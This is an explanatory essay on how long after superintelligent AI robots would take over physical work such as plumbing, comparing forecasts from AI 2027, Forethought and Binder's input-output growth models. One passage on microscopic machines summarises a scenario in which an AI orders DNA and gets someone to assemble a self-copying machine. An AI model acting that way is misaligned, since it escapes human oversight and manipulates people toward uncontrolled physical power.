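# How long after superintelligent AI would robots do plumbing and other physical work? Estimating the lag between cognitive and physical automation

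## What the lag is and how it can be measured

The lag between cognitive and physical automation begins when AI can do the thinking that people do for a living, including designing robots, and ends when machines do some stated amount of physical work, such as fixing pipes or wiring houses. Published guesses range from about a year to half a century, and much of that spread comes from people measuring different intervals.

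A May 2025 interview shows how easily this happens. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon overtakes the best people at everything. Douthat had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling with a refrigerator door, and asked whether robotics would speed up as well. Kokotajlo said it would. In that case, Douthat said, not only do podcasters and AI researchers lose their jobs, but "plumbers and electricians are replaced by robots". "Yes, exactly," said Kokotajlo, who explained that superintelligent programs, rather than companies run by people, would work out how to automate plumbing and would learn more from each real-world experiment.

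Douthat was willing to grant the robot's design but doubted the rest, because factories need land and supply chains, and people control both. He bet on five to ten years, while Kokotajlo guessed substantially less, perhaps one year if governments cut the red tape. Their interval starts when the best design for a robot plumber is already finished and ends at "tons and tons of factories". It leaves out the time spent on the design and the time between a robot leaving the factory and working in someone's home.

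### Mathematics and plumbing at the end of 2026

Automation of cognitive work is now far ahead of automation of physical work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day. The economic forecaster Damon Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

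One AI lab has been repairing people's plumbing for free, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. Human workers do the repairs while wearing sensors that record video, which the lab wants to use to train robots. A lab with a working robot plumber would have little reason to do this. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, notes that plumbers are near the bottom of several rankings of exposure to AI. Hiring trends seem consistent with this. Alter (2026), in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey on soaring demand for pipe fitters in their twenties and collapsing demand for legal associates of the same age.

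Building sites have robots, and the trade magazine Contractor (2026) reported in August that contractors' use of them had more than doubled this year. But the trades lack a machine that can take a plumber's place on a call.

### Why expect a lag at all

The usual explanation for this pattern is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, yet could not match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's later, shorter version: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had roughly a billion years to perfect sensing and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old and feels difficult only because people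 are not yet very good at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the idea more precise by arguing that evolution should have optimised a skill most if the skill is old and being better at it led to more surviving offspring. Grasping and walking meet both conditions, while mathematical research meets neither. As a rough test, Erdil suggests that if the best people far outperform the median person after equal training, evolution has probably not optimised the skill much, and AI should master it sooner. By this reasoning, which Erdil calls speculative, AI would automate research and software early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later.

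AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. The pattern could come from which tasks researchers choose to study. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks will show the pattern whether or not it holds for tasks in general. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a skill that machines could not learn, until deep learning succeeded at it around 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

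This seems right as far as it goes, so the paradox can't be used to estimate how long the lag will be. But the case for some lag doesn't depend on it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives two simpler reasons. Documents and other records of office work already exist in bulk, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. And once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid (a robot with roughly human shape and reach) would take years to reach a production run of millions. The second reason would hold even if robot control turned out to be easy.

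### Choosing a start and an end

Measuring the lag requires defining the event that starts it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is a higher standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ..." (quoted in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*). Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. One proof cannot settle that, because both definitions require ability across a wide range of tasks.

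The measured lag depends partly on what "remotely" covers. People already drive cranes and perform surgery over a link, so Binder counts such work as remote and concludes that AGI could learn to operate robots too. Someone who thinks of AGI as programming and paperwork will date its arrival earlier and then find a longer lag, even if they agree with Binder on the facts. Kokotajlo starts measuring later still, once superintelligence exists and the robot has been designed.

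For the end event, three milestones in plumbing are worth keeping apart:

- the first unaided paid job, in which a customer pays for a repair and a robot does all of it;
- the point at which robots do half of all plumbing hours;
- the point at which they do nearly all of them, say 95%.

The word "unaided" is needed because robots already do paid work with human help. *Would You Hire a Humanoid Robot to Clean Your Home?* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a San Francisco woman who tried a humanoid housekeeper at $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, though a person was steering it remotely. Teleoperation is good evidence of what a robot's body can do, but a human is still doing the work.

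Steve Newman's 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* shows how much a forecast can depend on the milestone chosen. It discusses a paper that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 below 1%. The paper's milestone was human-level robots, bodies included, available in mass quantities for under $25 an hour, which is much harder to reach than a single capable program in one data centre. Cost alone can separate the two milestones by years. On Newman's figures, the price of running a given level of AI falls about tenfold every two years, so a system that costs $1,000 an hour when it first works would take six years to reach $1.

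One person's estimates can differ in the same way. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years for AI that could maintain and expand its own physical base with every human gone, but 10 to 20 years for the step from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. The 50 years also include the wait for AGI, because they run from the day of the conversation. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not reach the self-sustaining milestone within 10 years. She and Lee disagree on substance here, since both are forecasting the same milestone from the same date.

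### Five stages, and why not to add them up

Five things have to happen between the start event and any of the end events. People or AIs have to design a capable machine, and factories have to produce it in large numbers. The machine has to become reliable, unlike the robot in Lee's example, which goes back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn down. Authorities have to permit it, and buyers have to choose it over a human plumber. Douthat's doubts were about production and permission. Kokotajlo's point about learning faster from experiments applies to design and, to some extent, reliability, so the two were partly arguing about different steps.

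It is tempting to estimate each stage and add up the results. That overstates the lag, because the stages overlap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they run like this, in years after the start event:

| Stage | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Production | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Reliability | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Permission | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Adoption, up to half of plumbing hours | 4 | 10 | 6 |

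The lengths of the stages add up to 18 years, but robots reach half of plumbing hours in year 10 because the stages overlap. Builders put up the factory while engineers are still changing the wrist, early machines log their failures, and buyers in the first towns to allow the robots don't wait for the last towns to allow them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder expects this overlap for design in particular, which "can happen during the buildout rather than before it".

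The steps toward physical automation can overlap only partly. An inspector cannot approve a machine that nobody has built, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, finds that a new factory needs at least six to nine months to start producing, even in China.

The table also shows why one short stage does not guarantee a short lag. If superintelligence cut the design time from two years to a few weeks, the later stages would start only about one year earlier, because production and testing were already due to start when the design was half finished. Faster production might not shorten the lag at all if buyers were still waiting for permits.

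### Doubling times, learning curves and S-curves

Three regularities turn up in nearly every estimate.

Most of the argument about robot production is about the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. After *t* years, a quantity with a doubling time of *T* years has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Six doublings would raise that to about a million a year. Humanoid output has lately doubled every six months, and at that pace six doublings would take three years. Output of industrial robot arms doubles about every eight years, and at that pace the same growth would take nearly half a century.

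A learning curve describes how unit cost falls as production grows. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses a 20% fall per doubling of production, the figure for solar energy, from a range of 5% to 40% across industries. A thousandfold rise in output is about ten doublings, which at that rate would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $11,000 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). The same robot would still cost about $60,000 at 5% per doubling, and about $600 at 40%, which is hard to believe for a machine with dozens of motors. The 20% rate has some outside support because it halves the cost in about three doublings, the same number that Forethought cites for the economy as a whole.

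Adoption follows neither pattern for long, because a share cannot grow past 100%. It tends to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly while a few early buyers try the product, quickly once it is common, and slowly again as the holdouts adopt it. A common formula for this is the logistic curve, in which the share at time *t* is 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *m* is the year the share reaches half and *k* sets the steepness.

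The curve can be used to estimate when each end event in the table would occur. If the first paid jobs come in year 4 and quickly amount to 1% of plumbing hours, and the share then takes six years to climb from 10% to 90%, robots do half the hours in year 10 and 95% in year 14. The same scenario therefore gives an answer of 4, 10 or 14 years, depending on the end event. If the climb from 10% to 90% takes fifteen years instead, the first job still comes in year 4, but robots don't reach half the hours until about year 20 or 95% until about year 30. Two people could therefore agree on when a robot will first do a paid plumbing job and still differ by about 16 years on when robots will do 95% of the work.

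### The answers on offer

Some estimates of the lag have very little support. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts claimed that highly capable robots would follow AI that can do knowledge work "within a few years at most". When a reader asked why, the writer mentioned recent progress in robot software and the investment it would attract, then conceded that "this is all handwaving".

The more developed answers fall into three groups. Kokotajlo and others estimate about a year, because they expect superintelligent programs to solve the engineering problems quickly and governments eager for the results to remove obstacles. Binder and others estimate several years, because they think AGI would soon work out what to build but making enough of it would cause most of the delay. Lee and others estimate decades, because they expect durable, cheap and dependable machines to take far longer to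 develop than the software did, and then to spread slowly.

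## The view that it would take about a year

Kokotajlo's guess of about a year starts from aircraft production in the Second World War. Replying to Todd's estimate of how fast robot production could grow, he first imagined a world without superintelligence where people wanted humanoids as badly as the Allies had wanted bombers. From a quick look at the data, he thought output of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in one to two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. He concluded that equal determination today could raise humanoid output from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years, which was similar to Todd's own figure.

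Kokotajlo then assumed that superintelligence had arrived and that governments would waive red tape, and guessed that output would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving. He called these "wild guesses", but said he found it easier to imagine things going faster than slower.

### From five years to one

The first part of the case is that governments and companies would have strong motives to automate quickly. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that a government racing China could not risk holding back if full automation meant growing 50% a year rather than 25%. Investors would supply the money, and the AI companies could buy the factories. In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. Todd thought robot makers might at first keep 90–99% of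 the price as profit, though he suspected that wartime incentives and coordination had been even stronger.

On management, Alexander's example is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the US government. Three years after the original request, it was producing a bomber an hour. He credits near-unlimited money, government backing, talented people and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Superintelligent AI would supply the talent. Kokotajlo adds that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so the usual bottlenecks can't be as rigid as people assume. Elon Musk is one man with a limited staff who think at human speed, while *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) pictures almost a million superintelligences phoning every supplier and watching every factory worker through a camera to tell them which part to install where.

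Design would speed up too. Kokotajlo imagines giving a superintelligence the current prototypes and two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford. Within a week it produces a plan to refit existing factories to build a million slightly better robots a year. People carry out the plan in six months, increasing output a hundredfold. If output kept growing at that pace, it would reach a billion robots a year 15 months from the start.

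The factories would mostly be car plants. Cars and humanoids both need batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and Kokotajlo thinks the required precision is similar. In his view, the first robots would only have to be able to replace factory and construction workers, even if they needed frequent charging, did some hand movements at half speed and wore out after a year. Others in the discussion objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car, so it would need more machine time per kilogram. Todd accepted that this might halve output, but that is a small change in an estimate that spans a factor of 100,000.

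A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo's five-year baseline needs tenfold growth every year, while by his own account wartime industry grew tenfold only once before slowing down. Todd also noticed this. The table applies the wartime pattern Kokotajlo described, with a tenfold rise over 18 months followed by yearly doublings, but runs it five times faster, the speed-up *AI 2027* assumes for superintelligence.

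| Humanoids per year | Growth from 10,000 a year | Wartime pattern | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100-fold | 4.8 years | 1 year |
| 12 million | 1,200-fold | 8.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 billion | 100,000-fold | 14.8 years | 3 years |

Yearly doubling may be too slow an assumption for such a young industry, since humanoid output has lately doubled every six months. At that pace, output would reach a billion robots a year in a little over eight years, or in about 20 months at five times the speed. Kokotajlo's inputs therefore suggest it would take two or three years to reach that rate. But plumbing doesn't need a billion robots, and his assumptions are consistent with output reaching a million a year within about a year.

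### The build-up in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The published scenario is more cautious than Kokotajlo's reply to Todd. In one of its two endings, the race between the United States and China continues, and in 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the economy and governments waive the usual rules. Displaced workers move there and build factories, following AI instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, about twelve months after superintelligence, the zones produce a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, or roughly an eightieth of a billion.

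In the other ending, the leading AI company slows down to make its systems safer but still starts converting factories in February 2028. America makes about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a tenth of its car plants could make 100,000 robots a month. They project a million a month by the middle of the year, counting driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment as robots. In May, a month after superintelligence arrives, the new robots match human dexterity for most kinds of movement and can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. But there are too few to take everybody's job. The Pentagon gets first pick, and most of the rest go to factories and construction sites. Robots become commonplace in 2029.

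By that account, a robot could probably do a paid plumbing job within months of superintelligence, but it would take longer for robots to do half of all plumbing work, measured in hours, because other buyers would get the robots first. The zones also solve only part of the permission problem. A government can suspend planning rules on a patch of desert, or on a few blocks of Detroit, as Alexander suggests for the early car-plant conversions, but plumbers work in other people's homes, where the ordinary rules would still apply.

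An appendix to the scenario defends the growth rates by comparing a car factory's weight with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes in all. Scaling from the Empire State Building, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tonnes. They argue that if a factory can produce its own weight in less than a year, a fully robotic economy might copy itself that quickly too. The comparison is too favorable, because the factory buys its steel, chips and many of its parts from elsewhere, while a robotic economy would also have to reproduce the mines, mills and chip plants.

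Alexander himself is sceptical of cutting the conversion to one year. He thinks three years is a fair historical comparison, though he admits he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his co-authors' research.

The AI Futures Project returned to the subject in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which describes a deal between the United States and China to hold back superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the deal but presents the effects that follow as predictions. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, lists two changes from the earlier scenario, neither of which is a change to the lag. Governments make different choices, and the date when AI research would become fully automated without a deal moves from 2027 to 2030.

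If anything, the new scenario has robots arriving earlier relative to AI. Robot production takes off in 2032, eight years before superintelligence and three years before AI matches the best human experts in every field. According to Hamamoto, the share of labour done by AIs and robots, weighted by value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035, although that figure includes office work as well as physical work. Governments charge for robot permits and cap economic growth at one doubling a year, which suggests the group thinks physical industry could grow that fast. Kokotajlo described people in the scenario's later 2030s living in apartment buildings that armies of robots had built in the previous few years, presumably including the plumbing.

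In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, so their disagreement with the group is almost entirely about what happens afterwards.

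### Microscopic and biological machines

All of this assumes that superintelligence would build recognisable robots in recognisable factories. It might instead design microscopic machines that copy themselves, a possibility Kokotajlo thinks people should take much more seriously than they do. In AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, an AI works out which proteins would assemble into a crude molecular machine, orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix the deliveries. The first machine then builds better ones. Kokotajlo treats this kind of scenario as the upper bound on speed, and human industry running about five times faster as the lower bound.

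Living things show that fast self-copying is physically possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that many plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. They describe an engineered alga that would double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Other organisms would eat it and turn it into useful materials, which floating factories would use to build large structures. Forethought also expects nanotechnology eventually, as a third stage after AI-directed human labour and robot factories. It thinks the amount of physical labour could then double in days or weeks. With current physical technology and abundant AI labour, it tentatively estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year.

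The probability of this route is hard to bound because it nearly eliminates the part of the lag that people know how to estimate, which is the time needed to scale up production. With a doubling time of half a day, a thousandfold increase takes five days, so nearly all the delay would lie in getting the first machine to work. Forecasts for humanoids can extrapolate from output figures, factory records and parts lists. Nobody has built a programmable self-copying machine that makes industrial goods, so there is no trend to extend and no set of similar projects to average over. Biology shows that self-copying machines are possible but gives little idea of how long a brilliant designer would take to build one, since evolution took billions of years and had no goal.

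I would be wary of giving this route either a negligible or a high probability. The tiny machines couldn't do plumbing themselves, so they would have to make larger ones, which would still need testing in real buildings. Governments might well be slower to allow a self-copying organism into the sea than to allow humanoid robots into homes.

### Can intelligence replace trial and error?

The one-year view is weakest for steps that require waiting on physical processes. Concrete has to harden, machine tools have to arrive, and a part meant to last a year has to survive something like a year of use.

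Willow Run took three years. If superintelligence had cut all the time spent thinking, arguing and waiting for decisions to zero, the project could have been finished in one year only if the steps that a planner can't hurry took no more than a third of the original time. For a fivefold speed-up, those steps could have taken no more than a fifth, or about seven months.

A lag of about a year is less absurd than it sounds. Denain and Rivière found that the fastest new factories in China start production in six to nine months, so people can already avoid much of the delay without superintelligence. But starting production is easier than reaching a high rate, such as a bomber an hour, and superintelligence could save less time where builders are already this fast. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, production would reach a million robots a month about five months after the conversion of existing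 factories began. Using existing buildings would help, but the plants would still need new equipment.

A shortage of parts could also slow production. Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force at a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid output to about 500,000 a year. Kokotajlo's first six months would require twice that. The limit should rise as suppliers expand, and the study doesn't model factories run by a superintelligence. A clever enough designer might find a joint that works with simpler gears, but someone would then have to make the tools to produce it and test how it wears.

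Intelligence can speed up some parts of testing robots for wear but not others. A thousand robots running for ten hours provide 10,000 hours of experience in a day, which is plenty for finding common software faults. But they won't expose a bearing that fails after 2,000 hours, because each robot has run for only ten. Running the robots day and night would expose that fault in about twelve weeks, and engineers can shorten the wait by adding heat or load if they know which kind of damage the extra stress accelerates. A superintelligence would probably know this more often than human engineers do. It could also choose materials it already understood, or accept a short working life, as Kokotajlo does, though that is easier to accept in a factory with spare robots than during a plumbing repair in someone's home.

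Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that superintelligent designers would still need real-world experiments, but think they would need substantially fewer than human roboticists do. They expect excellent simulations, better methods of transferring skills from simulation to real machines, and a stream of data from the large robot fleets that companies would already own. Each experiment could also test several ideas at once.

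Learning more from each robot built would help, though perhaps less than it first seems. Suppose a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each one. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, that is worth about 3.3 extra doublings, a one-time cut in cost of roughly half. After that, cost would fall at the old rate per doubling. To do better, the AI would have to keep improving at learning, or learn mostly from simulations, which don't depend on how many robots exist.

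People with factory experience tend to doubt that simulations will cover enough. In a 2026 exchange, a defender of the group's forecasts argued that if AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, they are probably also close to robots that can build and run power plants and mines. A commenter who had spent a lot of time in industrial plants disagreed, saying that even folding sheet metal is "brutally difficult" as a machine-learning problem. The defender may be right about the software, but better software doesn't shorten delivery times. The commenter listed raw materials and permits among the main delays, and expected that getting self-building factories running would take years even in an extremely aggressive case.

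Neither side can show how much superintelligence would reduce the number of physical trials needed. SpaceX and Willow Run show that some human organisations are much faster than others, so a further speed-up is plausible, but its size is unknown. The sceptics' construction times and failure rates also come from projects that people designed and managed. The most useful evidence would be how many prototypes robot makers need for each working design, and whether that number falls as AI does more of the designing.

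## The view that it would take several years

Nobody can yet measure how much a superintelligence would speed up engineering, so some researchers have instead estimated how long robots and factories would take to double their own numbers once machines can do all the physical work. Most of them get a year or two. There would be few capable robots at first, so their number would have to double several times before they did much of the world's work, which implies a lag of several years.

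Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, has made this argument in interviews since 2023. He describes a future in which growth depends on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its parts, and no longer on the number of people. Some living things copy themselves in days, so a guess that this economy would double every few months could be conservative. Later writers used factory data instead of biology. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, and Damon Binder followed in 2026 with a series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

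All three authors assume weaker AI than Kokotajlo does. Davidson and Hadshar assume plenty of AI workers who think as well as the best people, but no better. Binder assumes no new technology except what automation itself requires. Their estimates of several years are therefore longer than Kokotajlo's one year partly because they start counting from weaker AI. In the discussion under Forethought's note, a reader who shares the outlook of *AI 2027* guessed that Davidson and Hadshar expected progress to be two to four times slower than in that scenario, and was told that the two sides didn't seem far apart.

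### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar think physical output would start rising before there were many robots. People would do manual work under AI's instructions, as in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. The AI would also look for improvements across whole factories and coordinate large numbers of workers on complicated projects. This needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin soon after the start event, though Davidson and Hadshar expect regulation and people's ability to adapt to affect the pace.

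They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2× | People who lose office jobs take up manual ones |

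The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down. The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, the standard deviation was about 20% of average output. If output is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best of 700, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9 times. For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations, because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its old equipment.

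These numbers are generous. To reach them, AI guidance would have to bring every worker up to the level of the best one in 700. Multiplying the gains probably also counts some of them twice, since a firm may be productive partly because it has good workers. In a later calculation, Binder put the gain from good management far lower. A plant at the 90th percentile of American manufacturing gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that better management, research, software and training could close only a third of such gaps. On those figures the gain is less than a fifth, whereas Davidson and Hadshar use a factor of three. The doubling of the manual workforce is also doubtful, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

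The researcher David Manheim objected that the gain could be much larger than tenfold. In a normal distribution, nobody is far above the average, but if the true distribution has a fat tail, the best workers could be many times better than the rest, and copying their methods would be worth far more. Todd replied that studies of manual jobs usually find something close to a normal distribution, even with objective measures of output, though they could miss effects such as team morale. Manheim answered that these studies count things like dishes cooked, which vary little, while results such as profit vary a great deal.

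Two plumbers may fit the same number of boilers a week, for example, while one leaves a leak in every fiftieth house and the other in every thousandth. A count of boilers would miss most of the difference between them. But Manheim had no data showing fat tails among manual workers, and said that the numbers people collect wouldn't reveal them. Even if the best workers are far better than the rest, AI direction would help only to the extent that they know something the others could follow as instructions. It would help much less if their advantage came from years of practice.

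### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether AI advice makes people better at manual work. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory, with safety training but no teacher. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and the other half got the internet plus the best chatbots that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. The main measure was how many people completed three linked tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

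Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a real one. The researchers therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.6). People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

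The trial is weak evidence against Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Their twofold gain for individual workers is within the trial's range, and the trial didn't test better-run firms. The volunteers had to type questions or upload photographs, about 23 prompts a day, whereas Davidson and Hadshar imagine an AI that watches continuously and gives advice without being asked. Models have also become much better since the summer of 2025.

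The results for individual tasks matter more than the headline result. AI helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling. In that task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. AI helped least with assembling DNA, because the chatbots often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. An AI that met the definition of AGI would make far fewer of these cognitive mistakes. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that beginners wanted to see the work done. An AI that could show people what to do and correct them as they worked might help much more than a chatbot, but nobody has yet run that trial at this scale.

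AI-directed labour could shorten or lengthen the lag for plumbing. It would help people more quickly build the robot factories needed before robots can take over. But plumbing done by a human with AI guidance doesn't count towards any of the end events, and it could delay them. If guidance let each plumber do twice as many jobs, or let former office workers take up the trade, plumbing would become cheaper and robots would have to beat a lower price.

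### Factories that copy themselves

Robot factories are the second of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, before nanotechnology, and follow because human work can improve only so far. They expect demand for still more physical labour to lead to investment in robots that replace people, gradually at first, with people keeping the jobs where they held the greatest advantage. Once machines could do every job, they could also make more machines without human help. A whole set of factories would do this together, some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later designs would probably not need to be.

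The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. To estimate how fast it could double once robots made each other, Davidson and Hadshar first compare the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its equipment. Each dollar of physical capital yields about 48 cents of value a year, so the sector would take about two years to produce as much value as its equipment is worth. They think excellent AI management could cut that by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

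Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid would earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. This estimate is too short because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over many years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, they would constantly need new factories and would have to build each one within weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

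Both methods depend on rough adjustments by factors of two or more, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Davidson and Hadshar give a looser final estimate of "on the order of a few years". The estimates also assume that the robot economy reinvests everything it makes. In the discussion, one of Forethought's researchers pointed out that people consume about 80% of output today, and that doublings would take five times as long if that continued.

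Growth would speed up as robots got cheaper to make. If the cost of a robot halves with every three doublings, the rate of growth doubles over the same period. If the first doubling took one year, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would then take about 4.4 years instead of ten.

### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

Dividing a factory's output by its value leaves out the other firms that supply most of what the factory needs. A robot economy has to reproduce those suppliers too, including steel mills and power stations. Binder's method covers the whole supply chain.

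It uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. Together, the tables show what an industry consumes to make a dollar of output and how much capital it must have in place.

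A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines, the other makes materials, and robots do all the work for free. For each dollar of output, the machine industry uses up 40 cents of materials and needs 60 cents of machines in place, while the materials industry uses up 20 cents of its own output and needs $1.60 of machines in place. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

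| | Machine makers | Materials industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per year | $100 | $50 | |
| Materials used up per year | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| Machines in place | $60 | $80 | $140 |
| Machines worn out per year | $6 | $8 | $14 |

The materials industry produces the $50 of materials that the two industries use up. The machine makers produce $100 of machines, of which $14 replace worn-out ones, leaving $86 to add to a stock of $140. The economy therefore grows by 86/140, or about 0.61 per year. If new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in ln 2/0.61, or about 1.1 years.

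This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it for any number of industries. Write *x* for the list of outputs, *A* for the table of inputs used up per dollar of output, *K* for the capital in place per dollar of yearly output and *D* for the capital that wears out. Everything the economy makes must then go to one of three uses:

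*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

The solution gives both the growth rate *g* and the mix of industries that can sustain it. With any other mix, some industries would make things that the rest couldn't yet use.

Binder solved this for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. With free labour and factories running their present hours, the growth rate is 0.61 per year, which the invented numbers above were chosen to match approximately. In the economy that achieves this rate, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Coarser tables for other rich countries give rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data have known faults.

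### What each assumption costs

Labour wouldn't really be free, and other factors would also slow growth. Binder adds these factors one at a time. The table converts the resulting growth rates to doubling times in years.

| Added assumption | Present hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
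| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Goods and buildings take time to enter use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

"Wartime hours" means running plants around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, as American factories describe in a regular government survey. Binder expects robot factories to run somewhere between these hours and nonstop. Longer hours matter a great deal because the same machines produce more.

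Expensive robots would slow growth less than one might expect. Binder assumes a $30,000 body that works nearly all the time, replacing about four full-time people. At $30 an hour, it produces $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. But full-size humanoids now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so Binder also tries robot and computing costs ten times as high. At wartime hours, this lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to eighteen. In an August 2026 essay, Binder wrote that a tenfold cost increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, though the economy would still grow very fast by ordinary standards.

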